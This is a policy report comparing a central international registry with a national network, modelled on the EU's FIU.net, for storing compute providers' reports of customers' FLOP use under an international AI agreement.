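# Central registry or national network: where to keep compute providers' reports under an international AI agreement

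## What compute providers would report, and to whom

Compute reporting is a proposed way of checking whether countries keep to an international agreement on advanced AI. Companies that run large numbers of AI chips would tell an authority which customers used how much computing power, where and when. The reports could go into one database at an international agency, or stay with each country's authority, which would answer questions from the others. No country is known to pool such reports internationally yet, so most of the evidence on either arrangement comes from older systems that police forces and financial investigators use to share records.

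### Compute providers and training runs

A compute provider is a company that rents out or operates large numbers of AI chips, such as a cloud or data-center operator. Customers usually pay by the chip-hour and send their work over the internet. Some AI developers own their data centers, so they are their own compute providers and would be reporting on their own activity.

A training run is the process in which an AI model learns from data. Chips process vast amounts of text, images or other material and adjust the numbers inside the model a little at each step. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip or a whole data center can work.

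The formula that a provider would apply to each customer appears in Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026):

FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job reaches. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, running at 40% utilization for 87 days (about 7.5 million seconds), perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours because it bills for them. It may not know the utilization, in which case Avellar and Grunewald would let it apply a default figure or work backwards from electricity use. With a default of 30%, the same job comes out at 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter less.

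Regulators have focused on compute rather than data or algorithms for reasons Ansari (2026) gives in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Large runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny access to the chips, and anyone with the records can count the FLOP. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. A developer's own report is weak evidence, because a developer over the limit has an obvious motive to understate its total. A separate provider keeps its own records for billing. It may not want to lose a large customer, but an inspector can compare its figures with the developer's.

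In Baker and colleagues' scheme, verification means checking the uses of compute that operators declare and making sure there are no undeclared uses. Compute reports help mainly with the first task. The operator of a hidden data center files no reports, so finding the center requires other means, such as whistleblowers or national intelligence.

Any such scheme needs two limits, both measured in FLOP. The treaty threshold is the total above which the agreement restricts or inspects a training run. The reporting floor is the amount above which a provider must report a customer. The floor has to be lower than the threshold because a developer can buy from several providers and stay under the threshold with each. The floor also needs a set period over which a customer's use is counted. If providers report every six months, a run that spans two periods appears as two smaller amounts unless the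 rule counts them together.

### The contents of a compute report

No internationally agreed reporting form exists. The nearest thing to a draft is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), where KYC stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks. Under it, a US cloud company would report any foreign customer whose purchase could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would give the customer's name, address and owners, the estimated number of operations, the start and completion dates, and the chip model. Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler report, filed twice a year, with each customer's total FLOP and supporting billing records. Their separate list of customer checks adds the location of the computing and its intended use.

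Together, these give six fields that an international agreement might plausibly ask for. The last column is an inference about how a rival company or a foreign military could use each entry.

| Field | Likely content | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name, address, country of registration | Shows who buys from whom; can expose a defence contractor |
| Owner | Parent companies and the people in control | Often public already; sensitive where a state or investor holds a concealed stake |
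| Amount of compute | Total FLOP, chip type, chip-hours | Shows the scale and rough cost of a model before its release |
| Period | Start and end dates | Hints at when a competitor's model will be ready |
| Site | Data center or centers used | Gives a target for sabotage or attack |
| Stated purpose | For example, training a language model | Shows product plans or military work |

A commercial rival would probably value the amount and the period together most. A military reader would care more about the customer and the site, especially if the customer works for an armed force.

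The owner field matters because a developer can buy from one provider under its own name and from another through a subsidiary. The two providers' reports then match only if both name the parent. The Department of Commerce proposal defined an owner as anyone who had substantial control of the customer or held at least 25% of it. Resellers cause a similar problem, because the provider's records may name only the reseller. The same proposal would have required foreign resellers to report their customers to the US provider within 15 days, and the provider to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

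The customer's stated purpose is the least reliable field in a report. Someone with enough money can set up or buy a front company whose business explains heavy use of chips. Avellar and Grunewald expect cross-checks against business records to fail against such a customer. Providers have some ways to check whether a job is AI training. Ansari reports that software classifiers have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

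The Commerce proposal also asked for payment details, internet addresses and any thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the previous four years. An agency that only needs to add up FLOP would not need most of this information, which would be very useful to a hacker. It would not need the customer's code or data either. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Egan and Heim, is an early proposal for customer checks of this kind. As Ansari describes the idea, providers would track chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without opening the customer's files.

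### What governments collect in December 2026

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general system for compute providers to report the FLOP their customers use. Existing reporting requirements apply to developers and to companies that trade in chips.

The EU's AI Act puts the duty to notify on developers and places no matching duty on the companies that rent out the chips. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, the developer has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The Act calls the developer the "provider" of the model, a term that does not refer to the compute provider.

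In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set out duties for both groups. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, compute providers were to identify foreign persons training frontier models on their services and report them to the Department of Commerce. The January 2024 proposal for customer checks was meant to put this duty into effect. It left out accounts whose customers and owners were all American, so even in full operation it would have covered only part of the market.

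A second proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September, would have required both AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter on their current activities and their plans for the next six months. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster with fast internal connections. Owners would have reported a cluster's location and total computing power, which do not show which customers used it.

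President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and neither proposal has become a final rule. The government did carry out one mandatory survey under the order, in January 2024, of companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. Ansari takes the order to show that reporting by cloud providers is operationally feasible. That seems too generous, because the rule that would have made providers report their customers never took effect, and a survey of developers is poor evidence of how well it would have worked.

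The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, has since begun to collect some of the same information. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), companies that want to export chips of the Nvidia H200 class to China must list remote users who are located in, or have a parent company based in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The Bureau therefore receives the names of some compute customers, but it receives them before the export, and the list does not include the FLOP that each customer later uses.

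For years the larger gap was cloud computing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces it to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that renting out computing power did not count as exporting it. The Bureau's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows that gap. Exporters now need a license for chips they know will go to a data center that provides a significant volume of computing to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers must look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. Those already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

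According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule sets the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The January rule applies to chips rated below 21,000 units each, so it takes more than 570 of them to reach the limit. The limit measures capacity, like FLOP per second, so a data center can comply without working out how many FLOP a customer has used over several months.

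The November rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work as a unified whole. The definition doesn't make clear whether that would include four unrelated companies whose sites a customer joins for one training run. Exporters must also file certain reports if they want to ship to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the new license for those countries.

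The US government has the names of some remote users, and US rules require many data centers to know who owns their customers. The running total of FLOP per customer, which an international agreement would need most, remains in the providers' own billing systems. Ansari rates collecting this billing data as deployable today. The main limitation is that each provider sees only its own share of a customer's compute.

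### Where the chips are

A national network would spread the reports across countries only as widely as the chips, or the companies that own them, are spread. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of large AI clusters, and China about 15%. These shares are rough, because the dataset covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world total and companies have built a great deal since. If they are close, a network of fifty national authorities could still leave around 90% of the relevant records with the American and Chinese authorities.

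How reports are split among countries depends on whether the agreement sends them to the country where the chips are or to the provider's home country. The Department of Commerce proposal took the second approach. It required US companies to report and defined them to include their foreign branches, so a US company's branch in Malaysia would report to Washington. Because the large American cloud companies operate around the world, reporting by nationality would probably concentrate the records further.

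### Three places to keep the reports

A central registry is one database, held by an international agency, that contains the reports themselves. Providers send their reports to the agency directly or through a national authority, the government body that receives compute reports in one country. The agency's staff can search all the reports and add up a customer's compute use without asking each country. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency, one of several that Ansari lists, could hold such a database. The global compute registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, however, is mainly meant to track chips and components through the supply chain.

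In a networked exchange, each national authority keeps its own reports and answers queries from the others. An authority that wants information about a customer must either know which other authorities to ask or ask them all. The EU's FIU.net works in broadly this way, connecting financial intelligence units, the national bodies that receive and analyse banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

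With a central index, the full reports stay national, and an international body keeps a shared table showing which country holds a record on a customer. The table may also show the customer's total. If it shows only where records are held, authorities can make a hit/no-hit query, which returns only whether a match exists, and must then ask the country concerned for the details. If it also shows totals, the international body can add them up, but it then holds one of the most commercially sensitive fields in the report.

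### The four-country example

An example makes the designs easier to compare. A developer trains a model using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and buys equal shares of the compute from four providers, one in each of Countries A, B, C and D. The treaty threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the reporting floor is 10²⁵ FLOP.

Each provider supplies 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount that 10,000 chips produced in 87 days in the calculation above. That is three times the reporting floor, so all four providers must report the customer, each to the national authority of the country where its chips are located. But it is only 30% of the treaty threshold, so no single report indicates a violation. The four providers' combined total exceeds the threshold by 20%.

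A 20% margin is not large for figures of this kind. If the chips really ran at 40% utilization and all four providers applied a default of 30%, their reports would add up to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the run would appear legal.

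## How a central registry run by an international agency would work

In the four-country example, a central registry would receive a report from each of the four providers and add up the amounts. No published proposal describes the whole process, so most of the steps below are inferences from what an agency would have to do, with details from the proposals where available.

### The route of a single report

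The provider in Country A has nothing to report until the customer passes the reporting floor of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the run begins on January 1 and proceeds at a steady rate, that happens on day 29 of 87. The provider then files a compute report either with the agency or with Country A's national authority, which forwards it to the agency.

Providers may file late or not at all. To notice, the agency needs a list of the companies that ought to file. Even with that list, it cannot tell from a missing report whether a provider is hiding a customer or has no customers above the reporting threshold. It could require every listed provider to file each period, even if only to declare that it had no customers to report. A provider hiding a customer would then have to make a false declaration, which is easier to punish than a failure to file.

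The agency's software then checks the form. It can reject a report that names no owner, or recalculate the FLOP from the number of chips and the hours. Units are a likely source of error, because an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Two providers could therefore give figures for the same chip-hours that differ by a factor of two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule for this, which is to use either the number of operations in the original format or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

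A correctly completed report can still be false. Ansari found no independent technical check on reported training compute in existing regulation, and nobody has tested reporting by cloud companies against people who set out to deceive.

Next, the agency searches for earlier reports on the same customer. Identity errors do the most damage at this step. If one report names only a subsidiary, the agency opens a second file, and neither file might reach the treaty threshold. The agency can also merge the files of two unrelated companies with similar names, making one of them look like a violator. Spelling differences alone can cause either error when reports come from countries with different alphabets. A permanent number for each customer would help. OHGOOD (Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database), a proposed register of chip owners, would probably check each company's identity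 once, when the company opens an account, and require it to name the people who control it.

The agency then adds the new amount to the customer's total. If a reseller and the provider behind it both report the same chip-hours, the agency counts them twice. The customer may also have reached its total by training several small models that are each well under the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that compute providers could help an honest customer prove this.

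When the total passes a set level, the system alerts the agency's staff. In the four-country example, an alert at the treaty threshold would come too late. With monthly filing, the four reports add up to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of January and 8.1 × 10²⁵ at the end of February. The March reports would take the total past the threshold, but the run ends on March 28, before anyone files them. An alert at half the threshold would come with the February reports, when the run still had up to four weeks to go, but it would also flag more innocent customers. With the twice-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the agency would probably learn of the run in July, whatever the alert level.

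The agency would also have to revise the level from time to time. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, the biggest run in two years would be 16 times as large as today's biggest. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the agency they propose change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

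An alert would only give the agency reason to question the four countries that host the chips, and the customer's home country if that is a fifth. Any of them may answer slowly or refuse, citing national security. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, a state raises its concern with the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is not good enough, the first state can request an inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the United States and China must both approve each inspection, so either can block one on its own territory.

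As the last step, the agency should delete the report. Deleting it too soon would lose the history the agency needs for linking, but keeping every report would create a growing store of trade secrets that a thief could take. Scher and colleagues' articles set no date for deletion. A date would have limited effect anyway, because their agency forwards everything it receives to the United States and China and could not make either government erase its copies.

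### What the proposals would register

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and five include reporting of compute use, but only two would have compute providers check their customers. The comparison covers technical feasibility and does not settle who would run these measures.

A register of chips would do little in the four-country example, because it would list four cloud companies with at least 10,000 chips each but not the customer they share. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the general point that most AI development takes place on rented chips, so a regulator who knows only where the chips are and who owns them learns little about their use.

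A chip register would help the agency check whether providers' compute reports are complete. If a provider owns 50,000 chips and its reports account for only 10,000, the agency can ask about the other 40,000. There may be an innocent explanation, because the reports leave out customers below the reporting threshold.

The closest design to a central registry of compute reports comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Its paper *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a Global Compute Registry under a new international consortium that any country could join. Owners of large clusters would report each cluster's location and capacity, and any change of owner. They would also report everyone they give access to, with a verified identity and the type of use. The list does not include how much computing each customer used, so the consortium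 could not add up a customer's total from the registry as described. The paper proposes publishing yearly figures on the world's computing resources, but has no rule on who may read individual entries, how the consortium would keep them confidential or when it would delete them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, separates the agency from the registry. The International AI Agency would set safety standards and check companies and data centers against them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. The registry would be part of a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would stop exports of the best chips to countries that do not meet the agency's standards. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta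 would be enough to begin with. Belfield does not settle who would store the registry or who could read it.

Belfield's plans for cloud customers are more modest. Governments would share "limited, aggregated information" about data centers and cloud jobs, and auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized usage reports. Nobody could link the four reports in the example without customer names or a code that identifies the same customer in every report.

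OHGOOD would be an international non-profit body. Manufacturers would enter each new chip in its register, buyers would confirm each sale, and cloud companies would record rentals, perhaps within a week of the start, so the register would include some customers as well as owners. It would be public by default, although its operators might group or withhold the locations of sensitive sites. Cloud companies would probably resist making rentals public, because competitors could see who was renting chips and for how long.

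MIRI's ideas appear in two texts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 gives similar tasks to a Coalition Technical Body. Both texts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to declare every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. Splitting a run among four providers would not hide it under limits that low, because each share in the four-country example is 30 times the size of the largest legal run.

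States would also file a register of every group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s. The first version would be due 120 days after the agreement takes effect, with updates at least every 90 days.

The two MIRI texts differ most on confidentiality. The International Superintelligence Agency would keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would give all member states enough information to judge for themselves. The Coalition Technical Body would pass everything to the United States and China, so a developer in a third country would in effect be declaring its plans to the governments of its strongest competitors.

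Some of the most sensitive material might never enter a central database. Scher and colleagues require a declaration to include all the training code and data, but the agency's staff could examine both at the data center, and inspectors could not take copies away. They do not specify which parts of a declaration the agency would store.

| Proposal | What it records | Who files | Who may read it | Confidentiality |
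|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG: Global Compute Registry | Large clusters, their owners and users | Cluster owners | Yearly totals for the public; no rule for single entries | No rule |
| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Chips, from factory to destruction | Chip makers, sellers and resellers | Undecided, as is storage | No rule for the registry |
| OHGOOD | Chips, owners and rentals | Manufacturers, buyers, cloud companies | Everyone, by default | Possible limits on sensitive locations |
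| If Anyone Builds It: International Superintelligence Agency | Training runs and chip clusters | States | Agency staff; all member states after a violation | Declared runs stay secret unless they break the treaty |
| Scher and colleagues: Coalition Technical Body | Training runs and chip clusters | States | Agency staff, the United States and China | General duty to protect secrets, with no filtering for those two states |

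### Direct filing and filing through national authorities

CFG and OHGOOD would have companies file directly with the international body. Both MIRI texts would require states to file, so states would first have to collect the information from companies.

Because compute providers file directly with the agency, national governments cannot quietly edit or delay their reports, and the agency can see which company failed to file. The number of companies might be manageable. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control most of the data centers outside China that can train large models.

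Direct filing is hard to enforce because an international agency normally cannot fine a company or search its offices. Country A would have to pass a law requiring its providers to report, and could later repeal it. The OHGOOD proposal includes a deposit as a partial substitute. The manufacturer would pay perhaps 5% of a chip's price, and whoever owned the chip over the next five years would get the money back in instalments, less a penalty for inaccurate entries. This would encourage ordinary companies to keep their entries up to date, but a government that wanted to hide a training run could give up the money.

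National authorities have powers that the agency lacks. They can compare a provider's reports with its electricity bills, import records and tax returns, and they can punish false reporting. Nuclear safeguards similarly work through states. Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports to the IAEA, which sends inspectors.

Under this arrangement, though, the agency depends on the state whose compliance it is supposed to check. Country A's authority might leave out a military customer, or hold a report back until the run is over. The agency would not notice, because a country that withholds a report looks the same as one with nothing to report. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could deliberately undermine its own count of chips, and they rely on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections to catch this.

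A provider could also file the same report with both the national authority and the agency, so that the agency could compare the two copies. It would take less work for the provider to send the agency only a numbered notice that it had filed. If the national authority then held the report back, the agency would have a notice with no matching report.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave more of the work to providers. Governments or an international body would set the rules, and providers would keep customer records and usage logs, make them available for inspection, and report suspicious activity. This would produce fewer reports, but it relies on a provider recognising that something is wrong, and in the four-country example each provider sees what looks like an ordinary large customer.

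Neither direct nor indirect filing reveals a data center that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for 25 simultaneous runs like the one in the example, which needs 40,000. These figures cover only who owns the chips, which does not always show where they are.

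The agency's independence also depends on who controls its management. A provider that filed directly with the Coalition Technical Body would still be filing with an organisation that two governments control, because the United States and China would jointly appoint its head and each could veto its decisions. The International Superintelligence Agency would answer to a council of 15 countries that decides most matters, including inspections, by majority.

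### The case for a central registry

CFG's main argument for a global registry is transparency. The registry would show which companies control large amounts of computing power and who has access to it, which would help governments make policy and hold those companies to account. CFG adds that the risks of advanced AI are global and need a coordinated response. These are good reasons to share information, but governments could also share it through a networked exchange. CFG does not compare the two designs or point to a trial of either.

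The specific advantage of a central registry is that its staff can add up the reports without asking anyone. This follows from the design and needs no experiment. The proposals offer no evidence on whether all four reports would arrive, give accurate figures and name the right customer.

Belfield argues that companies do not want to give a dozen governments slightly different versions of the same information. This is plausible, but a standard form would solve most of the problem no matter where governments kept the reports.

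Belfield's stronger evidence is the IAEA, which has 178 member states and, according to most assessments, has monitored compliance well. Its record suggests that states will declare sensitive activities to an international agency if they get something in return. But the IAEA was founded in 1957, and states didn't agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s. Its inspectors can also measure nuclear material themselves, whereas an agency checking how many FLOP a finished training run used would probably have to rely mainly on the provider's own logs.

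Scher and colleagues also draw on the IAEA, whose staff must protect commercial secrets and face criminal penalties for leaks. They treat this precedent as showing that governments can set up such an arrangement, but not as proof that it would work for AI. Two of their examples also show that states can leave nuclear activities out of their declarations. Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA deal with Iran's undeclared enrichment and led it to demand a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production.

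In their own agreement, Scher and colleagues give the central agency only the functions they think must be central, such as maintaining the limits on training, partly so it can decide quickly. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort using the agency's unfiltered data, because Scher and colleagues believe both governments would insist on their own analysis. If so, the two countries with most of the chips would use a central registry mainly to obtain each other's declarations, and draw their own conclusions.

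## How a national network works: the EU's FIU.net

Governments that insist on analysing compute reports themselves could keep them at home and share only what a particular case requires. European financial investigators have worked this way for about two decades. Their network, FIU.net, links the financial intelligence units (FIUs) of the 27 EU member states and Norway.

### What FIUs do

A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money or financing terrorism must report this to the financial intelligence unit (FIU) of the country it operates from. Auditors, notaries, estate agents and some other businesses have the same duty. The FIU combines the report with other information, such as police records, and passes its analysis to authorities that can act on it. Some FIUs are part of the police or the justice system and others are administrative bodies, so their powers vary from country to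 country.

A national authority for compute reports would similarly stand between private companies and the rest of the state. Its reports would be easier to standardise than an FIU's, because a compute provider would report every customer above the reporting floor, whereas a bank has to judge whether a payment looks suspicious.

There would probably be fewer reports, too. According to the European Commission's *Assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019), Finland's FIU received about 9,000 reports in 2018 and Sweden's about 19,000. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips gives a rough upper limit on the number of compute reports. Suppose all those chips perform like the ones in the four-country example and run around the clock for customers who only just pass the floor of 10²⁵ FLOP every six months. Providers worldwide would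 then file about 25,000 reports a year. The real number would be much lower, because the biggest developers each use many times the floor.

### Requests and forwarded reports

Suppose the French FIU is looking into payments to a company whose director lives in Belgium. It enters the people, companies and transactions into a case file and sends a request to the Belgian FIU. The Belgian unit searches its own records, asks banks or the police for more if it needs to, and replies with what it has found and any limits on how France may use it. The French unit can keep the answer, but it cannot search the rest of the Belgian database.

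The reply depends on what information the Belgian unit can access. In April 2019 the European Commission asked FIUs which of 73 sources of information they could use. Of the 24 that answered, some had direct access to more than 30 sources and others to fewer than five. An FIU that cannot see property records, for example, cannot pass them on and may also have trouble getting them from abroad. According to the European Commission's *On improving cooperation between EU Financial Intelligence units* (2017), an FIU may refuse to provide a type of information that the requesting unit could not provide in return.

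The French unit will only send a request if it already suspects a connection with Belgium. Forwarding covers some cases in which a unit has no such suspicion. For example, an online bank in Lithuania might report a customer who lives in Spain and moves money only within Spain. The report goes to the Lithuanian FIU, although the bank is the only Lithuanian part of the case, and that FIU has to pass it on to Spain.

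The EU's new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism (AMLA) calls this a cross-border report. The sending unit forwards it before analyzing it. If the case has links to both countries, the sending unit instead sends a cross-border dissemination, which contains only selected key data. The sending unit does not expect a reply, but the receiving unit can ask for more information. These definitions come from AMLA's *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards*, published in July 2026.

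Either way, the receiving unit gets a copy of information it did not request. FIU.net therefore carries more than queries and replies, and some information ends up in two or more national databases.

### Matching records with ma3tch

In April 2014 FIU.net gained a third function, a matching tool called ma3tch, which helps a unit find out which other countries already have records on a person or company. FCInet, a related network for tax and financial crime investigators, uses the same technology and describes how it works. One organisation selects records from its own database, for example the names in its reports about a certain type of fraud. The software turns them into a filter, with codes in place of the names, and the organisation decides who receives it. Each recipient compares the filter with its own data and sees only the entries they have in common. Staff then check the hits and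 follow them up.

This amounts to a hit/no-hit query on many names at once. The staff check matters because the tool looks for approximate matches, so two people with similar names could produce a false hit.

A genuine hit shows that another country's FIU has the same person or company among the records it chose to put in the filter. It does not show what the person may have done, how much money was involved or when. To learn that, the FIU that ran the search has to open a case file and send a request. The absence of a hit is much weaker evidence. The other FIU may have no record of the person, but it may also have left the record out of the filter or received it after making the filter.

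### How much FIUs used the network before 2019

The most detailed figures on the use of FIU.net come from the European Commission's 2019 review. They mostly describe 2017 and 2018, when the EU had 28 member states.

In December 2017, 18 FIUs used ma3tch, up from 15 that February. The number of filters rose from 90 at the end of 2016 to 126 by April 2018, or about seven for each FIU using the tool, four years after its introduction. The Commission partly credited the increase to Europol, the EU's police agency, which had urged FIUs to use ma3tch, but concluded that they were still not using it to its full potential. The figures cover filters, not hits, so they do not show how many cases the tool connected.

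Forwarding had a worse record. In 2018, 16 member states sent fewer than 100 cross-border disseminations each, and six did not use that function at all. Some units put several reports into one dispatch, so the number of reports forwarded was somewhat higher. Even 100 is small next to the 9,000 reports Finland alone received that year. EU law had required FIUs since June 2017 to forward reports that concerned another member state, but only one country had substantially increased its forwarding since then.

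The Commission found that some member states were not complying with the law and several others were complying only in part. One reason was that FIUs disagreed widely about when a report was relevant to another country. The problem predated the legal duty. In a 2016 survey, which the Commission summarised in 2017, more than half of the FIUs that responded did not systematically share cross-border reports.

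FIUs were better at answering requests. They all generally did so, although some took about a month. This is probably because a unit notices when its request goes unanswered, but cannot notice when another unit fails to forward a report. The same would be true of compute reports.

A few FIUs also analysed cross-border cases together in pilot projects in 2016 and 2018. The results were good, and the Commission thought joint analysis could reveal connections that each country would miss on its own. But the participants had to cope with different national rules on what information they could obtain and share, and with different ideas of what the analysis was for.

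FIU.net also needed an upgrade and had recurring technical problems. At least half of the FIUs still used it as their main channel and switched to another only when it failed. Even for messages within the EU, four treated it as equal to Egmont Secure Web, which belongs to the Egmont Group, a worldwide association of FIUs. In 2016, some FIUs still processed reports on paper.

### Three hosts

A network without a common store of reports still needs someone to run the software and pay for it. The Commission shared the cost of FIU.net until 2015. It said the system began operating in 2002 in its 2017 paper, but gave the year as 2007 in its 2019 review. Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025) also gives 2002, and says the network began as an initiative of several national FIUs.

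Europol began hosting FIU.net on January 1, 2016. According to the European Commission, the move was meant to give the network stability and regular funding, and it also offered a chance to improve how FIUs and Europol exchange information.

The arrangement lasted about five years. In July 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, welcomed the Commission's plan to find a way of managing FIU.net that complied with data protection law (*Opinion 5/2020 on the European Commission’s action plan*, 2020). The EDPS's support suggests that there were legal doubts about Europol's role. The Commission took over as host in 2021. Web pages that still name Europol as the host are out of date, although Europol continues to use the network.

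AMLA, which is based in Frankfurt and began operating in July 2025, will be the next host of FIU.net. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024), the Commission must hand over management of the system by July 10, 2027. In June 2026, Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026) still described AMLA's hosting as being in the future. The legal text that Better Regulation reproduces requires AMLA to keep the system secure and running without interruption, and to add functions when FIUs need them.

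AMLA will do more than run the servers. Its *Single Programming Document 2026 2028* (2026) provides for a team of 27 delegates from national FIUs, a helpdesk, joint analyses of selected cases and regular reviews in which FIUs examine each other's work. AMLA also plans a central database, due to be fully operational in 2027, to which national supervisors will contribute details of the companies they oversee, such as risk assessments and penalties. It has deliberately limited the database to supervisory authorities, and banks' reports of suspicious transactions will stay with the FIUs. The EU has thus chosen a central database for supervisors and a network for FIUs, both under AMLA.

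### Changes since 2025

A new version of FIU.net went live on February 3, 2025, after about two years of work by the Commission and an advisory group of FIUs. Global Government Fintech quotes the Commission as promising better security, faster processing (including of large datasets), and a more stable system that works more easily with FIUs' own software. There were also plans to connect the FIUs of Liechtenstein and Iceland, which would bring the total to 30. The improvements address the failures described in 2019, but the announcement includes no figures on reliability or use.

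In July 2026 AMLA found that the messages still varied widely despite better software. FIUs often attached documents in different formats and with different amounts of detail, and incomplete submissions led to time-consuming follow-up questions. Part of the problem starts with the companies that file the reports. Malta's FIU, the Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit (FIAU), notes in its *AMLA Public Consultation* that businesses report suspicions differently in each member state. AMLA is drafting a common set of data for those reports too.

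For messages between FIUs, AMLA has written six templates:

- a request for information
- a response
- feedback on a response
- information that an FIU sends without a request
- a cross-border report
- a cross-border dissemination

AMLA decided against setting only general rules on content, because FIUs could still have sent each other incomplete information. Each template has mandatory fields for essential information and optional ones for details that an FIU might not have. After the consultation, AMLA also added a rule that will require follow-up messages to link to the original exchange, so that nobody sends the same data twice.

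AMLA sent the templates to the Commission for adoption on July 3 (AMLA, 2026). The mandatory content would apply 20 days after publication, but FIUs would not have to fill in the fields directly in FIU.net until July 10, 2028, because they first need to adapt their national systems. One respondent to the consultation wanted a single date, but AMLA kept both so that FIUs would start using the same content and terms sooner.

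A separate set of draft rules covers when a report concerns another country, a question that FIUs had answered so differently in 2018. On July 6, AMLA (2026) published objective criteria that FIU.net could apply automatically to structured data, reducing the need for case-by-case judgement. The consultation ran until October 6, according to International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges* (2026).

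It is hard to tell how much the network has improved since 2019. AMLA based its assessment of the templates' costs and benefits on professional judgement, because figures were unavailable and collecting them would have overburdened FIUs. One finding from a summit in Vilnius in October 2026 was that FIUs receive reports they cannot match across borders. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) records this as a worldwide problem, so it may apply less to the EU than to countries without a system like FIU.net.

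### The same functions for compute reports

Each function of FIU.net has a plausible equivalent for compute reports.

| Function | In FIU.net | With compute reports |
|---|---|---|
| Case file and request | One FIU asks another about named people, companies or transactions | One national authority asks another how many FLOP a customer used there, and when |
| Cross-border report | The full report goes to the country it really concerns | The authority where the chips are sends the full report to the customer's home country |
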